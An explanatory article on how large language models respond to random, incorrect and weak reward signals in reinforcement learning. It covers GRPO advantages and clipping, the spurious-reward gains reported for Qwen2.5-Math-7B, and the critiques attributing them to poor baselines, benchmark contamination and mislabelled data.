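# How large language models generalise from weak, random, wrong and irrelevant training signals

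## What generalisation means and when a training signal should be useless

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's behaviour on inputs it was not trained on. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train these models in stages. At every stage, a signal, such as a text to imitate or a score for an answer, determines how the parameters change. People ordinarily expect a model to learn no more from a signal than the signal contains.

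Several experiments seem to contradict that expectation. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other researchers have trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models outperformed the weaker ones. Researchers have also passed a trait from one model to another through lists of numbers. How surprising these results are depends on what the signals contained and what the models had already learned.

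### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most computation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that it took 90 to 95% of the total for OLMo 2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model is trained on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, without anyone marking anything as right or wrong. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable.

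Mid-training keeps the same next-token objective but changes the data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, in which developers mix specialised text (code, mathematics, instructions with responses) into the general corpus. Its benefits are narrow. In the paper's one-billion-parameter model, code in the mid-training mix cut the later prediction error on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while a maths mix left it unchanged. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training for the successor to OLMo 2. The mid-training data included worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. A "base model", which has finished only these stages, may therefore have seen a great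 deal of worked mathematics before it is trained on any reward.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, usually questions with answers that the model should imitate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, instead of imitating supplied text. A program called a verifier compares each final answer with a stored one, or runs tests on the code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the rewarded rollouts more probable. Because the model learns only from its own rollouts, a question that it never answers correctly provides no success to reinforce.

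### Many rules fit the same data

Generalisation within a distribution means doing well on new examples from the same source as the training data. Generalisation beyond the distribution means doing well on examples from a different source, such as another language, a harder level or a different kind of request. Training measures error only on examples from the original source, so the training objective leaves performance on other examples undetermined, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same error on the training distribution. Those predictors can still disagree badly on data from other distributions.

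In a classic example from linguistics, two rules explain equally well how "The dog can bark" becomes the question "Can the dog bark?" One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give the same question for simple sentences but not for "The dog that can swim will bark", where the first-auxiliary rule produces the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?" A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit equally well. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) applies this idea to language models by training them on text that fits several grammatical rules and controlling how much evidence they get for the right one.

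A pretrained model's inductive bias includes everything it learned in pretraining. A few thousand fine-tuning examples can't specify how the model should behave in every situation, so fine-tuning leads to some behaviour that fits the examples, and the model's existing tendencies determine what it does in situations they don't cover. This is one reason to expect that a small or poor signal might have large effects.

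### From rewards to updates

Most of the work on RLVR uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of G rollouts, and the verifier gives rollout i a reward rᵢ. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. If four rollouts have rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a reward of 1 gives an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a reward of 0 gives −1. The optimiser then raises the probability of every token in the first and last rollouts and lowers it for the two in the middle.

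A question contributes to the update only if its group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with k correct rollouts out of G, the basic update is a contrast between the correct and the incorrect rollouts multiplied by σ = √(k(G − k)) / G, which is zero when all the rollouts are correct or all are incorrect. From the recorded solve rates of 215,608 maths problems, they calculate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight.

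If a fair coin toss for each rollout replaces the verifier, the four rewards could again be 1, 0, 0, 1. The advantages and the update would then be the same as before, although the two favoured rollouts may both be nonsense. But the coin was equally likely to produce 0, 1, 1, 0, which gives each rollout the opposite advantage. All sixteen possible outcomes pair off in this way (the two unanimous ones give zero advantages), so the expected advantage of every rollout is zero. The same is true for a biased coin, because it treats all the rollouts alike, so their expected advantages are equal, and the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Since the coin tosses are independent of the text, the expected update is zero as well.

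*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in terms of information. If the reward is independent of the question, the answer and the history of the training run, the mutual information between the reward and the answer's correctness is zero. Replacing the verifier, even with one that counted every wrong answer as right, would not change the range of possible training runs.

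So we would expect a model trained on random rewards to drift, because individual updates are not zero, and perhaps to get slowly worse. We would not expect it to improve steadily by twenty points. However, this argument covers only the plain update. In practice, GRPO also clips large changes in probability, which can upset the balance between updates that raise probabilities and updates that lower them.

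### Ways for a signal to be bad

If a verifier misjudges right and wrong answers at the same rate ε, a correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one receives ε, a difference of 1 − 2ε. Much of the variation among bad signals comes from differences in ε.

With ε below one half, the signal is noisy but informative. *DeepSeekMath* mentions that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a dataset of human marks on steps of mathematical reasoning, are wrong. If mistakes at that rate fell at random, being right would still raise the expected reward by 0.6, and enough data would average the noise away. Labels from a weaker model are a harder case because the model tends to fail on the same kinds of question in the same ways, and a student that imitated it perfectly would copy those failures. Such labels can clearly train a student up to the teacher's own level, but they don't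 seem to explain improvement beyond it.

At ε = 1 the signal is systematically wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes an inverted reward, which gives 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, and a reward for matching an incorrect label, which is a wrong answer produced by the model's own majority vote. An inverted reward contains as much information as a correct one, because anyone who knew it was inverted could flip it back. But the optimiser has no information about the inversion and reinforces whatever earns the reward, so the natural prediction is that training will make the model worse.

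At ε = ½, the reward is a coin flip, statistically independent of correctness, so a correct answer gets no more reward on average than a wrong one. Rewards with little, no or negative correlation with correctness are called spurious rewards, and random rewards are the purest case. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on experiments by Shao and colleagues, notes that the random reward was the only one they tried whose advantages did not depend on what the model wrote.

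A reward computed without the correct answers can still be useful if, unlike a coin flip, it is related to correctness. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) uses a reward that depends on the format and length of a maths answer, with no reference answer. A rollout that breaks off before it states an answer is always wrong, so a reward for finishing in the proper format will correlate with correctness even though the program never checks the answer.

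Signals about another subject don't fit on the scale. Lists of numbers written by another model, or a narrow set of programs with security holes, may contain no mistakes by the standard of the training objective. A model trained on them should learn to write such lists or programs, but one would not expect its favourite animal or its attitude to people to change, because the data seem unrelated to either.

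### The answer is already in the question

Showing that a training signal carries no information about correctness doesn't settle whether it can help a model with mathematics. A well-posed maths question determines its own answer, so the conditional entropy H(Y | X), which measures the uncertainty left about the answer Y given the question X, is zero. Mao and colleagues use this to argue that whether training supplied new information about Y may be the wrong question. A weak model lacks the computation that gets from X to Y, and that computation can be hard even when X determines Y. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but recovering them can take an infeasible amount of computation.

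They borrow a measure called predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a restricted family of predictors can use. Processing can increase this usable information about Y even though it can't increase ordinary information about Y, just as sorting a pile of papers makes them easier to find without adding any. Training might likewise make information already in a model easier to use. This reasoning works best for mathematics and for programming tasks with exact specifications. It doesn't work for a question like "Who won yesterday's match?", because the winner can't be computed from the question.

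*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model still needs after pretraining to perform a task. Its measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's parameters. The program can include compressed training examples or small changes to the parameters. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the paper reports upper bounds. It tested maths, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and later training shortened that by several orders of magnitude. Since pretraining already puts this performance within reach, it is plausible that a poor training signal could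 do a lot. This doesn't explain how a random signal could, because even a program of a few kilobytes contains some information about the task, and a random signal contains none.

### New ability, elicitation or measurement error

When a score goes up after training, the model may have gained an ability it lacked. Training may instead have elicited a latent capability, meaning one the model already had but did not reliably show. The score may also have gone up without any change in the model's ability.

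A model may need very little input to show an ability it already has. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can score nearly as well as its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning when the experimenters choose the first two tokens of its answer and the model writes the rest. Two tokens are too few to teach a model algebra, so the base model must already have had the ability.

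The usual way to tell elicitation from new ability is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one correct answer in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.05, that is 5% for one try and 96% for 64. Researchers therefore sample the base model many times on the questions that the trained model gets right. If the base model produces correct answers, training made them more frequent rather than creating them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this for 29 school-level maths problems that a small Qwen model failed before reinforcement learning and solved after it. The base model's pass@k on them was 0.235 at k = 1 and 1.00 at k = 64.

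Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR models with their base models across several model families. The RLVR models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Because a wrong derivation can end in the right number, the researchers also read the solutions to the 25 school-level problems that the base model solved least often, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them.

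They acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random typing would produce a correct solution, so the claim that the base model can already solve a problem is meaningful only for a stated number of tries. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the problem in about 0.24% of attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, it solves the problem in 59% of attempts. This would look like a new ability if we drew only eight samples from the base model, because almost certainly none would be correct. It would look like elicitation if we drew two thousand, because at least one would very likely be correct. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates abilities in roughly this way, by improving simple skills until they combine into solutions that the base model did not produce. Part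 of the dispute is therefore about where to draw the line between eliciting an ability and creating one.

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends partly on the training method. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models produce a particular film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. Rewards for partial progress could teach behaviour that the base model practically never showed. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), giving the model a little help from a teacher on problems just out of its reach raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR did. Reinforcement learning can evidently add abilities, but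 with all-or-nothing rewards it mostly seems not to, at least in the small and medium-sized open models used in these experiments.

Measurement error can imitate both kinds of improvement. Every test limits how many tokens a model may write, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting points. On problems where the trained models had done better under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 0.80. The trained models had learned to finish in time, which is a real and useful change in behaviour, but a reader of the original scores would have mistaken it for better reasoning. On each of Yang's four test sets, the share of problems that only the trained model could solve exceeded the share that only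 the starting model could solve by at most 2.1 percentage points. This comparison allowed the starting models just eight tries, which if anything favours the trained ones.

A prompt template that doesn't suit the base model can also lower its score, and Ettinger and colleagues warn that fixing the template sometimes raises the score more than reinforcement learning does. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, is harder to spot. A model that has memorised an answer will produce it in at least one of many samples, so memorisation will look like latent capability when measured by pass@k.

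## Gains from random and incorrect rewards, and the checks made on them

Shao and colleagues tested how poor a reward could become before reinforcement learning stopped helping, by replacing the verifier in the usual RLVR setup with worse and worse substitutes. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba with extra training in mathematics, which is widely used in open research on RLVR. They took the training questions from DeepScaleR, a public collection of maths problems.

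At each step the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions, and GRPO used these 1,024 rollouts for eight updates in a row. Training ran for 300 steps. The main test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, with one attempt at each. The runs differed in what earned a reward of 1:

- With the correct-answer reward, the final answer had to match the stored one.
- With the format reward, the rollout had to contain a non-empty `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command in which the prompt tells the model to put its final answer. Anything could be in the box.
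- With incorrect labels, the answer had to match a particular wrong one. The untrained model had answered each question 64 times, and the researchers kept only the questions on which its most common answer was wrong. This run therefore also used fewer and harder questions.
- With random rewards, the program tossed a coin for each rollout.

They also tried labels from the model's own majority vote, right or wrong, and training on a single question.

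The untrained model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, and every one of these signals raised its score by at least 13 points. The reported gains differ between versions of the work. Interconnects, whose author co-wrote the paper, published the figures from the first release in May 2025. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticised the paper's baselines, quoted figures from a different early version. The June 2025 preprint has a third set of figures.

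| Reward | First release | Version quoted by Chandak and colleagues | June 2025 preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +24.6 | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | +23.2 | +26.5 | +27.1 |
| One question | +21.4 | +24.4 | +26.0 |
| Incorrect labels | +21.2 | +24.6 | +24.1 |
| Random | +15.8 | +21.4 | +21.4 |
| Format | +19.8 | +16.4 | +13.8 |

Shao and colleagues kept the gains of 29.1 and 21.4 points in the ICML 2026 conference version. Some of the changes in other figures may come from when the scores were measured. In the June preprint, the format reward had raised the score by 22.0 points at step 150 but only by 13.8 at step 300, while the gain from random rewards grew from 15.6 to 21.4. The format reward therefore looks better if training stops at step 150, and random rewards look better if it stops at step 300.

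Random rewards given with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, instead of 0.5, also led to gains of 15 to 20 points after a period of drift with no clear trend. At 0.001, only about one group of rollouts per step contains any reward. A probability of zero produced no change, because every advantage is then zero.

Shao and colleagues also changed their interpretation. In the abstract of the June preprint, they hypothesised that RLVR was bringing out useful reasoning learned in pretraining, and they left the mechanism to future work. In the abstract they revised in February 2026, they attributed the effect to the clipping step in GRPO and said the gains from random rewards did not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

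### Programs that nobody runs

The preprint's main clue to what training had changed was a habit the researchers call code reasoning. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program, then "output: 10.816653826391969", and finally the exact answer, 3√13. The model had no access to a Python interpreter, so it had predicted the output token by token, correct to the last digit.

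Before training, 65.0% of the model's answers on MATH-500 contained Python. The answers with Python were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. (One table in the preprint has 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Under most of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. Under the correct-answer reward it also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

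If accuracy with code had stayed at 60.9%, switching to code on every question would have added 11.5 points, roughly half of the gain from random rewards. The researchers also tested the link by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, which raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. When they instead withheld the reward from any rollout that contained the word "python", the format reward stopped helping. The incorrect labels still helped on MATH-500 as much as before, so something other than code must have been improving too. This may be a reduction in repetition, since Qwen2.5-Math models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, and a reward only for not doing so also raised their scores.

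Code reasoning would explain why the results depended so much on the model. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models the same way. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0%, improved substantially only with correct answers. Meta's Llama models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Neither OLMo2-7B nor the Llama models wrote code when solving these problems, so training had no such habit to strengthen. Forcing Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to start with Python lowered its score from 36.8% to 15.2%. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right less often with code (21%) than without it (40%).

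The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which lack the extra maths training, clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Random rewards therefore worked on far fewer models than incorrect labels did. In these experiments, they reliably helped only Qwen2.5-Math-7B and, more weakly, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which took over 100 steps to start improving and gained 4.9 points on a set of competition problems.

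### A starting score that was too low

Chandak and colleagues checked the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the scores the papers gave for models before reinforcement learning with those in Qwen's own releases and in a standardised evaluation. The papers' starting scores were much too low, which inflated the reported gains. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. In those cases, better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction would have achieved as much as the training, without changing the model's parameters.

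The data in the June preprint support the complaint. Shao and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts. Its default prompt gave the lowest score, 49.4%, and two prompts from other research projects gave 61.6% and 63.2%. The highest score, 68.8%, came from a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that typesetters use as filler. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanied the preprint, reports this 19.4-point gain over the default prompt as a separate finding. The gain is almost as large as the one from random rewards, and it needed no training. The researchers add that not every random text has this effect.

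The most damaging comparison is in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, and it concerns the chat template, the set of markers that divides a conversation into instructions, questions and replies. A base model has had no training on conversations in this form. With the official template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6% of MATH-500, close to Shao and colleagues' starting score. When the researchers simply gave it the question without a template, it solved 72.2%. Adding the gains in the June preprint to its starting score of 49.4% gives these final scores:

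| Reward | Final score | Compared with 72.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +6.3 |
| Incorrect labels | 73.5% | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8% | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | −9.0 |

The two sets of scores come from different evaluation setups, so a difference of a point or two is too small to be meaningful. By this comparison, only the correct-answer reward produced a clear gain, and random rewards raised the model's score about as much as deleting the template would have.

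The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the untrained model had the better test conditions. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not retest the trained models, which might also have done better with a better prompt. In the June preprint, the researchers repeated both training and testing with different prompts, which provides some evidence on this. Runs with three of the prompts ended at similar scores despite starting at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%. This suggests that a better prompt alone produces most of the gain that training would otherwise have produced, though it doesn't rule out a small real improvement from training as well.

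A rough calculation supports the same conclusion for the format reward. With the default prompt, the grading program could read 78.9% of the untrained model's answers. If unreadable answers never counted as correct, the model's score of 49.4% means that it was right on 49.4 / 78.9 = 62.6% of the readable ones. Making every answer readable, with no change in accuracy, would therefore raise the score by 13.2 points, close to the 13.8 that the format reward produced. The agreement may be partly luck, since the format reward stopped working when the researchers ruled out Python, and the Lorem ipsum prompt improved the score far more than it improved readability. Random rewards can't have worked through readability alone, because nearly every unreadable answer would have had to be right.

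So the baseline check removes most of the evidence that spurious rewards made the model better at mathematics, and this applies to random rewards as much as to the others. But training changed the parameters, and the score under the same prompt rose by 21 points. This gain is still puzzling, since it is no clearer how random rewards could teach a model to cope with an unsuitable template than how they could teach it algebra.

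### Memorised test questions

The problems in MATH-500 have been on the web for years, often with solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tests whether Qwen was trained on them. Each model received the first 60% of a problem's text, without a template, and continued it with the most probable token each time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Both models scored 0% on LiveMathBench, a set of problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model.

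Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these truncated problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. This comparison is weak evidence, because Llama scored only 1.6% in the same conditions even when it got the whole question, so we can't infer anything about its memory from its failure on partial questions. Qwen's 2% score on truncated LiveMathBench problems is weak evidence for the same reason, since it answered only 7% of the complete ones. The verbatim completions are solid evidence, and they leave little doubt that the text of many MATH-500 problems was in Qwen's training data.

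This evidence doesn't settle whether the model had memorised the answers, because a model that can recite the rest of a question may still work out the answer. Shao and colleagues give an example that pure recall can't explain. Asked to write 999 in base six, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a program and gave 4323 instead of 4343. When they changed the number to 1000, it wrote nearly the same program and correctly gave 4344. But when they reworded the question about 999, describing it as a number of objects to express with the digits 0 to 5, the model used no code. Interconnects suggests on similar grounds that Qwen had trained on problems with the same wording as the test but different numbers. That would be a subtler kind of contamination, in which a question's wording triggers a method the model has learned.

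Testing on problems that the model can't have seen is a direct way to check whether contamination matters. The AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, publishes 30 new problems each year. On the 2024 problems, Shao and colleagues found gains of 15.3 points from correct answers and about 10 from each of the format, incorrect-label and random rewards. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, correct answers had a clear advantage, and the changes from the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. This matches the memory test, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given 60% of the text and completed 20% of the 2024 problems exactly and none of the 2025 ones. But with 30 problems a year, one problem is worth 3.3 points. Shao and colleagues regard differences under about two points as possibly meaningless, and they suggest a reason other than contamination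 for the result, which is that the newer problems were less like Qwen's pretraining data.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* therefore introduces a larger test, called RandomCalculation. A program builds arithmetic expressions by using the four basic operations to combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. The expressions take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate, and there are 1,000 for each number of steps. The researchers used the 5-step and 10-step sets, training on 700 expressions from each and testing on the other 300.

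Many of the answers are long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, which the model would almost never match exactly. The correct-answer reward in this experiment therefore gives partial credit. For a model's answer a and a true answer b it is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer that is off by 0.5 when b is about 8586 earns roughly 0.75. One that is off by 4 loses the whole of the first half but almost none of the second, and earns about 0.5.

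With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, and its average score ended up higher than the untrained model's best score from 16 attempts. Training with random rewards was unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and incorrect labels did no better. With the inverted reward, which is given for any wrong answer, performance collapsed quickly. Random and incorrect rewards did produce some small gains on 5-step problems, which the researchers attributed to the model learning the answer format, but these gains faded on 10-step problems. They conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this by looking for the parts of the network that retrieve the memorised answers.

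The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen at everything, and it counts against the idea that a model only needs to be strong at maths for them to work. It is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains on MATH-500, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Its problems are pure arithmetic with no words to interpret, the training set is small, and the correct reward gives partial credit while the random one gives only 0 or 1. If random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, they would help only where that tendency is useful. Writing Python may help with a geometry problem but do little for a long sum, which the model still has to calculate without running the code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, 2026) proposes a model of how spurious rewards could help even without contamination.

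The gain from correct answers also appears on the problems used to check for contamination, both the 2025 competition problems and the arithmetic, but the gains from random rewards and incorrect labels mostly disappear. As with the baseline, however, contamination could explain only what the model already had available to elicit, not how random rewards elicited it, because a coin flip doesn't depend on which answers the model had memorised.

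### Correct answers among the incorrect labels

In the original experiment, incorrect labels were only 5.0 points behind correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026) read 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels for *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases the label was the right answer in a different notation, which the checking program had failed to recognise.

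They then checked the whole set. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each question, a program compared the labels with these lists, and a second model judged the labels the program had not matched. The researchers finally checked a sample of 100 of the second model's judgements and found no errors. This process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. The first sample suggests that it may have missed some correct labels, because if only 16.4% were correct, a random 20 would include eight or more only about 1% of the time. Any that remained would have made the cleaned data look better than it should.

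Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong labels. It scored lower than a model trained on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on problems from the AMC, an easier competition in the same series. It also did no better than a model trained with the format reward. In the original experiment, incorrect labels had beaten the format reward by 10 points, which was the main sign that a model could learn more from wrong answers than how to present an answer.

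Averaged over the tests, the model trained on wrong labels scored higher than the untrained model at pass@1 but lower for every larger number of attempts, by up to 6.1 points. On MATH-500 the two scored about the same at pass@1. Training on wrong labels had made the model more consistent but reduced the range of problems it could solve. The model trained on correct answers stayed ahead of both.

The training records suggest why. The wrong labels were the untrained model's most common wrong answers, so the model produced them easily and earned 149% more reward on average than it did with correct labels. Its outputs were also less varied than with correct labels, and its answers to AIME problems were shorter, averaging 932 tokens against 1,343. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model is rewarded for answers it already tends to give and stops exploring alternatives.

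It isn't certain how much of the change from 5 points to 9 comes from the cleaning. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate ten times higher than Shao and colleagues, and trained for about twice as many steps. Their model trained on wrong labels peaked around step 200 and then declined, so a longer run would widen the gap even with the same data. But the damage grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, which is hard to explain by the training settings alone. None of the five improved versions of GRPO they tried made up for the damage. With half the labels wrong, all five finished at least 3.1 points behind ordinary GRPO on clean data.

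They found the same with human mistakes. They corrected by hand 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for turning English questions into database queries. Five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This result matters more in practice than the experiments with deliberately bad labels, because real datasets contain errors of this kind.

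After this check, incorrect labels seem to help about as much as a reward for putting something in a box. This fits one of two possible explanations that Shao and colleagues had offered, which is that even a wrong label rewards good presentation, because a rollout can match it only by finishing and stating an answer that the program can read. Their other explanation was that many wrong labels are close to the truth and so reward reasoning that is mostly sound. The cleaned data give little support to this second explanation, at least as a source of gains beyond format.

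### Coin flips, fixed random answers and the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang describe the earlier findings as showing that models can learn from "random noise", and they call those findings invalid. But they never tested coin-flip rewards. Their noisiest condition gave each question a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its answer, and training on these labels left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. Random labels and random rewards work differently, so this drop is not a failed replication of the random-reward result. The other kinds of wrong reward also work differently from one another.

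| Signal | What earns a reward | Effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Luck, decided anew for each rollout | +21.4 on MATH-500 (Shao and colleagues); no reliable gain on RandomCalculation |
| Fixed random answer | Matching an arbitrary number | Collapse to well below the starting score (Zhu and Kang) |
| The model's own mistake | Matching a wrong answer that the model often gives | +24.1 on MATH-500 with uncleaned labels (Shao and colleagues); about level with the format reward after cleaning (Zhu and Kang) |
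| Inverted reward | Any wrong answer | Rapid collapse on RandomCalculation |

Rewards assigned by coin flip almost always vary within a group of 16 rollouts, so nearly every group produces an update, and on average these updates favour no answer over any other. When the label is a fixed random number, rollouts rarely match it, so usually all 16 get no reward and the group has no effect. When a single rollout does match, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others −0.26. This pushes the model strongly towards whatever led to the arbitrary number and weakly away from everything else, including the correct answer. Because the label is the same each time the question comes up, these pushes add up, whereas those from coin flips tend to cancel. This probably explains the collapse, though Zhu and Kang did not test it.

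Some of the supposedly incorrect labels were found to be correct, but this doesn't affect the results for random rewards, which don't use labels. Zhu and Kang's results also don't show that their data would have made random rewards fail. Random rewards could be expected to fail in their setup anyway, because they made one update from each batch of rollouts, whereas Shao and colleagues made eight. GRPO's clipping step acts only once the model differs from the version that generated the rollouts, so it never acts with one update per batch. When Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, or switched clipping off, random rewards no longer improved the model on average, although a few of the runs without clipping still reached high scores by chance.

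## How random rewards can push a model in one direction

Updates that average zero can still shift a model's probabilities in one direction. Suppose a model chooses between two options and gives one of them the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a parameter. At z = 2 the probability is 88.1%. If a coin toss moves z up or down by 1, the probability becomes 95.3% or 73.1%, which averages 84.2%. The average value of z is still 2, but the average probability has fallen by almost four percentage points.

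Mao and colleagues give the general version. Under coin-flip rewards the gradient, which tells the optimiser how to change the parameters, averages zero, but its covariance C does not. If η is the learning rate, a smooth measure f of the model's behaviour changes on average by about

(η² / 2) · tr(∇²f · C)

where ∇²f is the curvature of f and tr, the trace, sums the diagonal of a matrix. C depends on the rollouts, and therefore on the model and its prompts. The result can be positive or negative, so the formula gives no reason to expect better answers in particular. AdamW, a common optimiser, adds a complication, because it rescales each gradient using a record of earlier ones. Its steps need not average zero even when the gradients do.

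These effects don't depend on clipping, but Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which can bias the average gradient itself.

### How clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. For each token, the algorithm tracks a ratio r, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With a clip of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once r exceeds 1.2 if its rollout has a positive advantage, or once r falls below 0.8 if the advantage is negative. Updates that would bring r back towards 1 still count in full.

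Now let a fair coin decide the rewards, and assume that the tosses behind the next update are independent of the earlier updates. Each token is then equally likely to get a push up or a push down, except where clipping removes one of them:

| Ratio r | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

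Outside the clipping range, the average update always pushes the token's probability back towards its original value. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) derives a similar result. Without clipping, advantages unrelated to the text cancel exactly, even if an older version of the model wrote the rollouts. Clipping removes updates that would move the model further in the direction it has already moved. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026) also concludes that GRPO in practice is not strictly unbiased.

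The upper limit matters more for unlikely tokens. A token at probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before clipping starts to pull it back, though a large update can overshoot that limit because clipping restricts the incentive rather than the probability itself. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never applies to it or to any other token above 0.833 (1 / 1.2). Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing Python, which happens to go with better answers.

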